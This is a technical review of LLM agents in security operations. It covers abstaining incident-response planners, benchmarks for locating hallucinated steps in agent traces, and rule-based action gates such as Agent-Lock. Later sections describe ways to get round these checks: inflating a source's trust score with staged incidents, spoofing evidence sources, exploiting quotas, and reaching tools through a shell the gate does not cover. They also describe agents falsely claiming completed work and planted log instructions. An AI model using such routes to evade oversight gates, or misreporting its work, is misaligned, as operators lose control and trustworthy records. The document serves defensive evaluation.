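Some studies compare the agent's steps instead of its answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks involving tools. When repeated runs used similar sequences of tools, 90.2% of the results were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences differed. Differences in the details passed to each tool didn't predict errors. Those details still matter in security operations, because one of them may be the name of the machine to isolate. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes an agent whose repeated runs mostly agreed on a wrong answer for 21 of 94 questions.

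### A planner that can abstain

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, applied agreement to response rather than triage. Their planner starts with logs from an attack and recommends actions until the team has contained the attack, established its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, fixed the weakness and restored services. At each step, the planner

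1. asks a language model for N candidate actions (three in the tests),
2. asks the model to predict T_i, the recovery time remaining after each one, counted in further actions,
3. calculates an agreement score from the predictions, and
4. abstains if the score is at or below a threshold γ, or else picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

The agreement score is

λ = exp(−(β/N) Σ (T_i − T̄)²)

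where T̄ is the average prediction and β controls how quickly the score falls as the predictions spread out. The tests used β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9.

| Predicted actions remaining | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | Acts |
| 5, 5, 6 | 0.82 | Abstains |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.55 | Abstains |
| 5, 60, 120 | about 0 | Abstains |

The predictions 5, 5 and 5 pass even if all three are wrong. The last two rows use examples from Hammar and colleagues, who describe 10, 11 and 12 as similar estimates, although the threshold in their tests would reject them.

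If the predictions are whole numbers, 5, 5, 6 is the smallest disagreement three candidates can have, so the planner acts only when all three predictions are identical. It then chooses an action at random, which is its rule for ties. It would also abstain when one action is better than the others. For example, a single traffic filter can sometimes both contain a flooding attack and shut the attacker out, which might produce the predictions 4, 5, 5. These also score 0.82. Fractional predictions, such as averages over several simulated recoveries, would let the planner act despite small disagreements. With 5, 5 and 5.33, λ is 0.98.

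The score compares predicted recovery times, not the actions themselves. Isolating a database server, blocking an address and changing a firewall rule could all receive a predicted recovery time of 5. The planner would treat them as consistent, although they may rest on different explanations of the attack.

When the planner abstains, it gets feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen. The feedback can come from an expert or from trying the action in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. The planner adds the feedback to the prompt and asks the model for new candidate actions.

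Hammar and colleagues prove that this process eventually finds the best action, but only if the model already chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the feedback so far. There is little reason to expect a language model to do that. In their experiment, the choices showed no noticeable improvement after about eight rounds of feedback, and eight rounds could be a long wait during a live attack.

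#### What counts as a hallucinated action

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected recovery time, assuming every later action is the best available. Examples include patching a flaw that doesn't exist and shutting down an unrelated machine.

This definition classifies an action as a hallucination if it makes no progress, regardless of the evidence behind it. Isolating the right server because of a login the agent invented is therefore not a hallucination, but a reasonable precaution based on accurate records is one if it turns out not to help. The planner also counts actions rather than hours or damage, so disconnecting one laptop counts the same as disconnecting a whole office.

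### What the 5% guarantee covers

The threshold of 0.9 comes with a mathematical guarantee. To set it, the researchers collected 100 sets of candidates and calculated λ for each. They checked by hand that the action the planner would have chosen from each set was hallucinated.

Suppose a team has n such scores, sorted from lowest to highest, and wants the planner to act on at most a share κ of hallucinated candidates. It sets the threshold at the score in position

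k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a new hallucinated set comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking. The planner acts only if the new score is above the threshold, so

P(acts | hallucinated) ≤ 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ κ

With 100 scores and κ = 5%, k is 96 and the probability of acting is at most 5/101, or about 4.95%. A 5% limit requires at least 19 scores, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. With fewer, the planner always abstains.

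This method works less well when the same error recurs across answers. If five of the 100 hallucinated sets had perfect agreement, the threshold would be 1 and the planner could never act. The team would have to accept a higher limit or find a score that separates the cases better.

Hammar and colleagues call the 5% a bound on the hallucination probability, but it is the probability of acting given that the chosen action is hallucinated. An analyst would usually want to know the reverse, the probability that an action is hallucinated given that the planner acted. If h is the share of candidates that are hallucinated and s is the share of sound candidates that pass, that probability is

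0.05h ÷ (0.05h + s(1 − h))

when the planner acts on exactly 5% of hallucinated candidates. The table assumes that 70% of sound candidates pass.

| Candidates that are hallucinated | Candidates the planner acts on | Executed actions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 51% | 3% |
| 50% | 38% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% | 39% |

The guarantee holds in every row. In the last row, most candidates are bad and the planner rarely acts, but nearly two in five of the actions it takes are hallucinated.

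The planner builds on *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), which limits a different quantity. According to *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024), that method limits the share of all questions, including those the system abstains on, that receive a hallucinated answer. A system that abstains on most questions could meet this limit even if a large share of its answers are wrong.

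#### Unfamiliar attacks and repeated attempts

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which an unfamiliar attack may not. The model may recommend the same standard response three times because it fails to detect what is different about the attack, so repeated answers would agree on hallucinated actions more often than they did during calibration. Suppose 90% of candidate actions are hallucinated, and the planner acts on 30% of those instead of 5%. If it still acts on 70% of the sound candidates, 79% of executed actions would be hallucinated.

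λ would not reveal this change, because agreement on bad actions looks the same as agreement on good ones. A team would have to test the planner on attacks held out of the calibration data. It would also need to recalibrate after changing the model or the prompt, since either could change the scores. Even for familiar attacks, 100 candidate sets from a handful of incidents would contain less information than 100 independent ones. The paper doesn't report how many incidents its calibration sets came from.

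The 5% also applies to a single attempt, so if the model keeps proposing hallucinated actions after feedback, each new attempt is another chance for one to pass. With an independent 5% chance each time, a hallucinated action would pass within three attempts about 14% of the time. The feedback should make later candidates better, but it also changes the prompt, so those candidates may no longer resemble the ones used for calibration.

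### Results on 25 incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on 25 incidents from four public datasets, which included ransomware, web attacks and multi-stage intrusions. For the planner, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-14B on incident response, and they averaged the results over five runs. They compared it with three larger models from the first half of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and the full DeepSeek-R1. The planner needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other three, needed 16.21.

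The hallucination probability was 0.06 without abstention and 0.02 with it. At about 12 actions per incident, that means roughly 6 hallucinated actions across the 25 incidents instead of 18. If errors are independent, a 2% chance per action still means that about 21% of 12-action plans will include at least one hallucinated action.

The measured 2% is also higher than one might expect from the guarantee. If 6% of candidates were hallucinated, and the planner acted on 5% of those and 70% of the sound ones, only about 0.5% of executed actions would be hallucinated. The extra errors may come from repeated attempts, differences between the test and calibration incidents, or a lower pass rate for sound actions.

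The planner made 2.24 feedback requests on average, and about half of them (1.13) interrupted someone or started a test unnecessarily.

A bigger problem is that Hammar and colleagues don't say who or what wrote the feedback, which explained why the proposed action would or wouldn't work. They had prepared a correct response plan for each incident to score the results. If the feedback drew on those plans, the planner received hints that nobody would have during a real attack. They also don't mention giving the rival models any feedback. A fairer test would give every model the same number of explanations from the same source. It would also include a version of the planner that requests feedback at random, to show how much of the improvement comes from the timing of the requests.

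### Looking ahead with the same model

The model that proposes the actions also makes the planner's predictions. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, had already studied when such predictions are good enough to choose between actions. The planner in that paper always acts and never asks for feedback.

The planner tracks recovery with six yes/no values, one for each stage. For each of three candidate actions, the model predicts which values will change, proposes a next action, predicts again and continues until all six are "yes". It runs this simulation three times per candidate. If the simulated recoveries after isolating a server take 6, 7 and 8 actions, the estimate for that action is 7. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest estimate.

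Lookahead cut the average recovery from 20.87 actions to 13.46, though the scoring counted an action with unnecessary steps as two. Gemini's average is 16.21 in both papers. Taken at face value, the two sets of results suggest that about two-thirds of the later planner's lead over Gemini existed before the planner received any feedback.

But the lead over the best rival came mostly from one of the four datasets.

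| Dataset | Actions to recover, lookahead planner | Actions to recover, best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 14.39 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 12.71 (o3) |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 (Gemini 2.5) |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 (Gemini 2.5) |

Comparing the planner with the best rival on each dataset puts it at a disadvantage, since nobody would know beforehand which model to use. But its large lead is on data from the researchers' own test network. They had also used attacks on that network to create the first 500 training examples, which Gemini 2.5 and o3 then helped expand to 68,000. Those attacks included all three software flaws that the paper names for this dataset: SambaCry, Shellshock and CVE-2015-1427. The planner may have done well there partly because it had learned how to respond to them.

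#### How accurate the predictions must be

The 2025 paper proves that lookahead will choose a useful action if at least one candidate is useful, the planner runs enough simulations, and

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time from any useful action, ‖J‖ is the longest expected recovery time from any starting point, and ‖J̃‖ is the model's prediction of ‖J‖. The prediction error η is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each outcome, taken for the situation and action where that sum is largest. If the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong outcome in that case, η is 0.02.

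Suppose every useful action saves at least one step, so δ = 1, and the model predicts the longest recovery correctly.

| Longest expected recovery | η must be below | Probability the model may misplace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 actions | 0.012 | 0.6% |
| 13 actions | 0.0027 | 0.14% |
| 21 actions | 0.0011 | 0.05% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because J describes recovery when the model acts without lookahead, which took 20.87 actions on average. In that row, even the model's worst prediction would have to misplace less than about 1/1,800 of the probability. A model that is right 99% of the time would fail the condition in every row, so the proof offers almost no assurance for a real planner. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lookahead can still work when the model fails it, as the results suggest.

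Lookahead also can't help if every candidate is hallucinated. If each of N candidates is independently hallucinated with probability h, the probability that all of them are is hᴺ, which falls quickly as N grows. To estimate h, Hammar and colleagues checked 30 sampled actions. With a sample that small, the true rate could exceed the observed one by up to 28 percentage points at 99% confidence. An observed rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 38%, in which case all three candidates would be hallucinated about 5% of the time.

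The candidates aren't independent, because they come from the same model and the same logs. If the model always hallucinates on 10% of incidents and never on the rest, h is 10%, but all three candidates are hallucinated 10% of the time, not the 0.1% that independence would give. In the experiment, hallucinations fell roughly in a straight line as N increased, much more slowly than the formula predicts. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the planner didn't fully meet the condition in their proof and point to the small number of simulations. Errors shared between candidates could also explain the result, and running more simulations wouldn't remove those errors.

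### Testing the action instead of predicting it

With a digital twin, a system can observe what a command does instead of relying on the model's prediction. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) uses a conventional planning algorithm to decide which machine to recover first, replacing repeated calls to a language model, which the paper describes as unreliable. A small language model then writes the commands, and the system tries them in the twin before using them on the network.

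On a test network with five servers and three attack scenarios, this system recovered successfully more than 90% of the time. Its recovery rate was 33.6% higher than that of the larger language models it was compared with, though the planning algorithm and further training may account for some of the difference. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) also replays the suspected attack in the twin, which tests the model's account of what happened as well as its proposed response.

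In the web-server case, a twin could show that blocking 127.0.0.1 cuts the server off from its own services, even if three predictions had agreed that the block was harmless. But the twin would have to include those services. If it left out a forgotten scheduled job, that job could still fail on the real server when the agent acts.

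## Finding the faulty step in an agent's trace

A trial in a digital twin can show that an action causes harm, but not which earlier step led the agent to propose it. Trace detectors analyze the agent's whole trace to find that step. They aren't reliable yet. On a benchmark of general agent tasks, the best of 13 models identified the right step in 41% of faulty traces.

### One misread timestamp

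Suppose an agent investigates an alert about a new administrator account on a file server. The alert gives the time in UTC, but the server's logs and the maintenance calendar use local time, which is five hours behind.

| Step | What the agent does | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that someone created the account "support2" at 02:10 UTC | Nothing |
| 2 | Notes the time as 02:10 local time | It was 21:10 the evening before |
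| 3 | Searches for logins from 01:40 to 02:40 local time and finds none | The search covers the wrong hour |
| 4 | Finds planned maintenance from 02:00 to 03:00 and concludes that a technician created the account | The maintenance began almost five hours after the account appeared |
| 5 | Dismisses the alert | An intruder created the account |

A detector could do three things with this trace. Detection is deciding whether the trace contains a hallucination. Localisation is identifying the first faulty step, which is step 2. Explanation is saying what went wrong in that step, which is that the agent read UTC as local time.

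Flagging step 5 is little help because an analyst would still have to work out why the dismissal was doubtful. If the agent repeated only that step, it would probably dismiss the alert again, because its notes would still show no logins and a maintenance window at the right time. Steps 3 and 4 are reasonable if the time in step 2 is right, so a reviewer who reads either one alone may find no fault in it.

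Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the faulty step by what happens when someone corrects it. Let y be the agent's answer, y* the right answer, and y(t) the answer the agent reaches after someone corrects step t and the agent redoes the later steps. When y is wrong, the faulty step is

t* = the smallest t for which y(t) = y*

The word "smallest" matters because correcting the last step, such as by changing "benign" to "malicious", always gives the right answer. In the example, correcting the search window in step 3 might also be enough, but step 2 comes first.

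Under this definition, an error doesn't count as a hallucination if the answer is still right. If a technician really had created the account, the trace would count as free of hallucination even though the agent misread the time. A security team would still want to know about that error, since the same mistake could later make the agent miss an attack.

### Where the test traces came from

The three main sets of test traces come from outside security operations. AgentHallu, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 693 traces, 443 of which contain a hallucination. The traces average 7.6 steps and come from seven agent frameworks, most of them running GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. The agents answered questions about general knowledge, science and maths, or carried out tasks with tools.

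Ten annotators labelled the traces with access to the correct answers and to worked solutions written by two language models. Even with this help, they agreed on the step where the error began only 77.9% of the time before discussing their differences. They agreed on whether a trace was hallucinated 98.9% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also removed the easy cases by having four models label every trace and dropping any trace on which all four agreed. They later scored the same four models on the remaining traces. This filtering probably makes the scores understate how well detectors would do on ordinary traces, and it may put those four models at a disadvantage against the other nine.

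An easier way to get labelled traces is to insert the errors deliberately, so that their locations are already known. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this to build the HaluCheck benchmark in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They took existing English and Chinese agent traces and had a language model introduce an error into one step, then rewrite the later steps to fit. But when the researchers checked samples of 100 traces by hand, they judged 92% of the inserted errors valid in English and 84% in Chinese.

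Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, collected 225 traces in which teams of agents answered 42 questions about simulated industrial equipment, such as whether a chiller's water flow had been abnormal. They identify the six models behind the agents only by number. An LLM judge and a human reviewer labelled each trace separately. Of the 224 traces with a complete human label, 153 contained a hallucination. The reviewers' file included the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first, which may have raised their agreement with the judge.

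### Deciding whether a trace contains an error

The simplest detector is a prompted LLM judge, which receives the task, the trace and a description of what counts as a hallucination. On the industrial traces, the judge flagged 141 of the 153 hallucinated traces and 36 of the 71 clean ones. Its F1 was 0.855, compared with 0.812 for flagging every trace. The judge also had the expected answer to each question, which a detector in a live investigation would not have.

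GPT-5 was the best detector on AgentHallu, with 70.6% accuracy. The published averages imply that GPT-5 flagged about 64% of the hallucinated traces and 17% of the clean ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 81% and 52%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 traces, 50 of them hallucinated.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces flagged (of 50) | 32 | 40 |
| Clean traces flagged (of 950) | 166 | 497 |
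| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 8% |
| Faulty traces with the right step named | 16 | 21 |

An analyst using Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to review more than half of all traces. GPT-5 would flag far fewer for review but miss 18 of the 50 faulty ones.

Half the traces in HaluCheck are faulty, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the English traces (72.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the Chinese ones (64.6%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50% in Chinese, the same as a detector that flags every trace. Models could answer "uncertain" for half a mark, but they almost never did.

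#### Trained classifiers

A team can instead train a smaller model on labelled traces, which would cost less to run. Badave and colleagues trained three models: one evaluated each step alone, another checked whether each step followed from the earlier ones, and the third processed the whole trace at once. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.533 to 0.590, well below the 0.812 for flagging everything. The best of them ranked a hallucinated trace above a clean one 69% of the time. These results aren't surprising, since the models were trained on only 225 traces.

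Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on thousands of examples from HaluCheck. Both models improved on HaluCheck's test set but got worse on AgentHallu. They may have learned patterns specific to the models that inserted the errors, which would not help them find errors that agents make on their own.

A yes/no rating of whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified did much better than any of the trained classifiers on the industrial traces. Hallucinations appeared in 94% of the traces that failed this test and 9% of those that passed. Badave and colleagues suggest using the rating to monitor agents as they work, but the benchmark software assigns it only after a trace has ended. Deciding whether reasoning is justified is also already most of the work of finding a hallucination.

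### Naming the step

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best localisation score on AgentHallu, 41.1%, compared with 32.7% for GPT-5 and 8.7% for random guessing. Its lead over GPT-5 came from flagging more traces, since both models identified the faulty step in about half of the hallucinated traces they flagged. Explanations were also weak, with Gemini's averaging 2.4 on a five-point scale when graded by GPT-5.

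HaluCheck reports localisation only for the faulty traces that a model correctly flagged, so the table does the same for AgentHallu. The table also gives the accuracy of a detector that flags every trace.

| Test traces | Best detection accuracy | Accuracy from flagging everything | Best localisation, among faulty traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHallu | 70.6% (GPT-5) | 63.9% | about 58% (GPT-5-mini) |
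| HaluCheck, English | 72.4% (GPT-5.4) | 50% | 76.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| HaluCheck, Chinese | 64.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 68.1% (Qwen3-30B-A3B) |
| Industrial traces | 78.6% (LLM judge) | 68.3% | Not reported |

The last column can mislead. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best localisation score in Chinese, but its detection accuracy there was 46%, which is worse than guessing. A detector that can locate the faulty step in a correctly flagged trace is not much use if it can't tell which traces to flag.

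Qwen3-32B identified the right step in about 41% of the faulty traces it flagged on AgentHallu and 69% of those it flagged on HaluCheck's English set. Because the same model scored higher on HaluCheck, the higher localisation scores there don't show that newer models have solved the problem. HaluCheck's inserted errors seem easier to locate than AgentHallu's natural ones, although the two tests also used different prompts. Across the 14 models that Qiu and colleagues tested, accuracy on the English traces had a correlation of only 0.17 with accuracy on AgentHallu, so a ranking based on inserted errors is not a reliable guide for choosing a detector.

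#### Reading one step at a time

Liu and colleagues improved localisation by showing the judge the trace one step at a time and stopping at the first hallucination it reported. GPT-5's localisation score rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's best. Its detection F1 fell from 70.2% to 68.5%, and it used 25,454 tokens per trace instead of 7,426.

In the file-server case, a judge working this way would assess step 2 before seeing the empty search or the maintenance window, which together make the dismissal look sensible. A team could also run the judge during the investigation and correct the time before the agent searches the wrong hour. But every step is another chance for a false alarm, and each false alarm would interrupt the agent.

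The faulty step is harder to find in long traces. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 named the right step in 40.3% of hallucinated traces with five steps or fewer, and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. A short triage run might take five steps or fewer, but an investigation that follows an intruder across several machines probably won't.

### Errors that detectors miss

Tool errors were the hardest to locate on AgentHallu. They include wrong settings in a tool call and calls the agent should have made but didn't. The five commercial models identified the faulty step for 11.6% of tool errors on average, compared with 54.9% of reasoning errors. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reached 19.4% on tool errors. Among errors in finding information, badly chosen search queries were the hardest to locate.

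Poor search terms and missing searches also lead security agents to dismiss real attacks, so trace detectors may be weakest at catching the errors that matter most to a SOC.

On HaluCheck, models detected 73% of planning errors on average, compared with 82% of tool errors and 84% of misread results. Tool errors may have been easier to detect because an inserted error often contradicts something else in the trace. For example, if a user asks about one machine and the agent queries another, the judge can compare the two names, whereas it has nothing to compare if the agent leaves out a search.

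The judge of the industrial traces found 78 of the 95 skipped steps and false claims of completion. But it found only 3 of the 17 cases where an agent referred to something that had never appeared in the trace, and 4 of the 21 where a conclusion didn't follow from its premises. In 59 of the 141 traces that both the judge and the reviewer flagged, they disagreed about which types of error were present, but a detection score counts all 59 as successes.

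In one industrial trace, a tool for finding anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned an empty result, but the agent that wrote the summary reported anomalies. The security agents in the ALERT-BENCH tests tended to make the opposite mistake and dismiss attacks after empty searches. In both cases, the detector has to detect that a result is missing and that the agent treated it as an answer in the next step.

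### Looking beyond the written reasoning

The judge of the industrial traces read the agent's stated thinking and its final response. If an agent writes that it confirmed a result, a judge may accept the claim even if the agent never checked. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) warns that an agent could exploit this trust to earn credit for work it didn't do.

That paper tested the problem by inserting failures into agents' runs, such as an action that changed nothing. When the agent's claims contradicted the final state of the system, two judges with access to the trace flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. A verifier that compared the agent's actions with the final state caught 97% of all faulty runs and flagged 2% of clean ones.

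After a security agent reports that it has isolated a laptop, a checker could similarly query the device-management system to see whether the laptop is isolated. Dismissing an alert changes nothing on the network, so the checker has no new state to inspect. It can still compare the agent's account with the recorded queries and results, which are better evidence of what the agent did than its written reasoning. In the file-server case, the recorded query would show that the agent searched the wrong hour.

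A detector sometimes needs facts that are in neither the agent's reasoning nor its tool results. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a model trained to mark the step where a prompt injection entered a trace and the later steps it corrupted. The model also receives a list of the user's contacts, because the trace alone can't show whether forwarding a document to someone is normal. A detector for security work would similarly need information about which accounts and scheduled tasks are normal in the organisation.

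Other detectors read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it produces each word. A small classifier called a probe learns to predict from these numbers whether a statement is false. Qiu and colleagues cite two studies of such probes, from 2023 and 2025, both of which concern statements in text. Good results on those statements wouldn't show that a probe can find a missing search in a long trace. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which a team using a commercial model through its provider usually doesn't have.

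### Errors in security investigations

Anand and colleagues' benchmark of attack investigations shows what a trace detector would have to find in security work. In its 51 scenarios, built from Windows and Linux logs, models triage alerts or look for particular attacker behaviour, such as moving to another machine or stealing data. The models read sections of the logs they are given rather than choosing their own searches, so their outputs are explanations, not multi-step traces.

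Many of the errors were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported an attack in 116 of 145 benign log sections from a large public dataset, while GPT-5 did so in 12. Of the 19 false positives shared by at least four of the five models, 17 relied on the order of events, usually along with suspicious names. In one case, the Windows desktop had started a script program, which ran `invis.vbs` and `login_keys_64bit.bat`, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that this sequence was typical of password theft or keylogging.

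Those events did happen, and only the conclusion was wrong. The industrial judge caught this type of error in 4 of 21 cases. In AgentHallu, Gemini 2.5 Pro located a larger share of reasoning errors (64%), but 82 of those 118 errors were in maths or science, where a detector can often redo the working.

Four of the 19 shared false positives involved activity, such as changes to Outlook's spam settings, that Anand and colleagues thought was hard to label without outside context. A detector can't get that context by rereading the trace.

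The models also missed attacks. Of the 19 instances in the public dataset of an attacker moving to another machine, Gemini 2.5 Flash found seven and GPT-5 found one. When a model misses an attack, its trace often contains no faulty sentence for a detector to locate.

*HunterAgent* (2026) comes closer to a test of error detection on security data. The system reconstructs attacks after the intruder has hidden or destroyed some of the evidence. A language model proposes the missing events, and a fixed program checks each proposal against the surviving records. On four datasets, the system reached an average F1 of 0.861 and lowered the rate of hallucinated attack paths from 61.5% to 6.4%. It stops when too little evidence survives, to avoid inventing an attack, even if that means missing a real one.

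The 6.4% figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how many false proposals the checking program caught. The program checks the reconstructed attack but not the steps the agent took to produce it. It might reject a login placed at the wrong hour, but it wouldn't identify the step where the agent confused UTC with local time.

A security team could measure that directly using HaluCheck's method. It could take traces from closed investigations, change a time zone, remove a search or swap two machine names, and have the agent redo the later steps, so the team would know where each error began. The test should also include some of the agents' real mistakes, since detectors that do well on inserted errors may do much worse on natural ones.

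## Rules that block an unsafe action

An action gate can stop a harmful action without finding the mistake behind it. The gate compares each requested action with fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. In a small synthetic test of a gate called Agent-Lock, harmful or incorrect actions fell to zero, from 14% on benign cases and 22% on adversarial ones. These rules work best for machines that someone has marked as critical, and do much less to stop the agent from isolating an ordinary laptop by mistake.

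### A request to isolate a domain controller

A domain controller checks logins and permissions for a Windows network, so isolating it can lock out a whole organisation. In the February 2026 workshop paper *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington gives the example of an agent that finds high processor use on a domain controller, wrongly concludes that the machine is mining cryptocurrency and shuts it down.

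Under Agent-Lock, the agent can't run the command itself. It has to submit a structured request, which for a mistaken isolation might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate host |
| Target | DC-01 |
| Justification | Cryptocurrency mining |
| Risk level | High |
| Evidence | A numbered log record, its source and the agent's confidence (0.95) |
| Rollback | End the isolation of DC-01 |

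The gate checks the format and then looks up records kept outside the model. An asset register lists each machine's owner and its importance, from Tier 0 (most critical) to Tier 3. Other records list the roles of user accounts, current maintenance windows, approved changes, and how many disruptive actions the agent has taken against a machine or account. The gate also has a map of the connections that monitoring and login services need, and a trust score for each source of evidence.

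DC-01 is in Tier 0, and a fixed rule blocks any request to isolate or shut down a Tier 0 machine. The gate applies the rule whether or not the mining was real, so neither a persuasive justification nor a planted instruction can change the result.

The gate therefore also blocks the request when the agent is right. In Agent-Lock's published control loop, a blocked request returns an error to the agent and adds a log entry, but only an "escalate" verdict pages a person. If an intruder did control DC-01, the analysts might not hear about it. A team could avoid this by escalating such requests instead of blocking them.

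An agent's gate could also offer a less disruptive action. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Defender software contains domain controllers by restricting only the network functions an attacker is using. It does this without an LLM agent. Defender also lets teams exempt machines from automatic containment, but Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it can weaken protection against serious attacks.

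### The guarantee for critical machines

Addington proves that no action Agent-Lock executes can disrupt a Tier 0 asset, given three assumptions:

1. The register labels every Tier 0 asset correctly, and the gate treats unknown machines as Tier 0.
2. The tools that carry out an action have no effects beyond those the gate has modelled.
3. An attacker can alter at most one log record per decision and can't change the gate or the register.

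The proof is short because the rule depends only on the type of action and the target's tier. It requires the register to be protected, but the limit of one altered log record is unnecessary because the proof would hold however many the attacker altered.

The assumption that machines are labelled correctly is probably the hardest to meet. Treating unknown machines as Tier 0 protects a server that is missing from the register, but not one listed in the wrong tier. If staff turn an ordinary server into a domain controller, the register may still list it as Tier 2. Agent-Lock copies the register every hour and can reuse a stored tier for another 60 minutes, so the gate could apply the old label for almost two hours after someone corrects it. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) warns of a similar problem with Microsoft's automatic isolation, which Microsoft limits to user workstations.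 The software may treat a critical machine as a workstation if nobody has tagged it properly.

The second assumption can fail when an action affects a machine it doesn't name. Changing a firewall rule could cut off DC-01 even though the request names the firewall as its target. Agent-Lock has a separate rule for this, which blocks any series of actions that would disconnect monitoring or login services. How well that rule works depends on how accurate its map of network connections is.

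The paper's sample code also covers fewer actions than its proof. In the proof, disruptive actions include revoking a user's access and changing access rules, but the sample Tier 0 rule covers only isolation and shutdown, so a team that copied the code would not get the full guarantee.

Finally, every action has to pass through the gate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves more generally that no model output can cause a forbidden action if a correctly built gate checks every action and contains no language model. An agent with a general command shell could bypass the gate if the shell can reach the same tools. The theorem covers only what the system executes, so the model may still recommend the forbidden action to an analyst.

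#### Limits on repeated actions

Several actions can do harm together even if each is acceptable alone. Agent-Lock escalates when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds. An agent could take three a minute, or 180 an hour, without exceeding this limit, so a team also needs quotas over longer periods.

However, an attacker can exploit quotas. Suppose the gate allows ten isolations a day. An attacker could infect ten unimportant laptops, let the agent isolate them correctly, and then attack a more valuable machine, whose isolation would have to wait for a person.

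### How a source gains trust

Agent-Lock gives each combination of source and field a trust score τ between 0 and 1. A disruptive action outside Tier 0 requires evidence with a score above a threshold. After the agent acts, the score changes according to the outcome:

τ_new = (1 − η)τ + η × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the evidence and the action proved sound and 0 if they didn't. The rate η controls how quickly the score changes.

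Addington proves that these updates can't weaken the protection of Tier 0, which doesn't use the scores. Addington also proves that a bad outcome can only reduce the set of other actions the gate allows. But a good outcome can enlarge that set. Suppose η is 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 and a source starts at 0.2. After 14 good outcomes in a row, its score is 0.82 and its evidence can justify isolating a machine. An attacker who can write to that source could trigger 14 minor incidents that the agent handles correctly, then plant a false record.

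The score also falls slowly. If the attacker starts to abuse a source with a score of 1, three bad outcomes lower the score to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.73. The gate would allow all three harmful actions and block only the fourth. It might allow more, since a team can take days to learn that an isolation was a mistake. A safer rule would cap the score of any field that outsiders can write to, however good its record.

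The sample code has a more basic weakness. It looks up the trust score using the source name the agent wrote in its request, and it checks only the first piece of evidence. If the agent took a claim from text a website visitor supplied but named the endpoint monitoring tool as the source, the gate would apply the monitoring tool's score. To prevent this, the gate should retrieve the record and read the source from it.

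### Fifty synthetic cases

Addington tested Agent-Lock with a GPT-4 agent on 50 synthetic incidents, running each one five times. The incidents combined features of recorded network traffic from a public dataset with made-up alert records. There were 20 real threats, 15 unusual but benign events, 10 logs with planted instructions, and 5 fake logs that implicated the organisation's own machines. A violation was any destructive or incorrect action the agent carried out in the last three groups.

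| | GPT-4 without a gate | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful responses to real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations on benign events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations on planted instructions and fake logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Checking the format alone prevented few violations, because a harmful request can be well formed. The full gate blocked 6% of valid responses to real threats. It added an average of 54 milliseconds of delay, compared with the two to five seconds GPT-4 took to respond.

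The test covered only the checks on individual requests, not the cleaning of log text, the limits on repeated actions or the rule that protects network connections.

The zeros are also uncertain because each comes from only 15 cases, run five times each. If all 75 runs were independent, the true violation rate could still be about 4% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). But runs of the same case are likely to end the same way, and if only the 15 cases count as independent, the rate could be as high as 18%.

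The other violation rates are hard to interpret. No whole number of violations in 75 runs rounds to 14% or 22%, and the paper doesn't explain how it calculated them. Both percentages would match a denominator of 50, with 7 and 11 violations. If Addington divided by all 50 cases instead of the 15 in each group, the agent without a gate failed on 7 of the 15 benign cases (47%) and 11 of the 15 others (73%).

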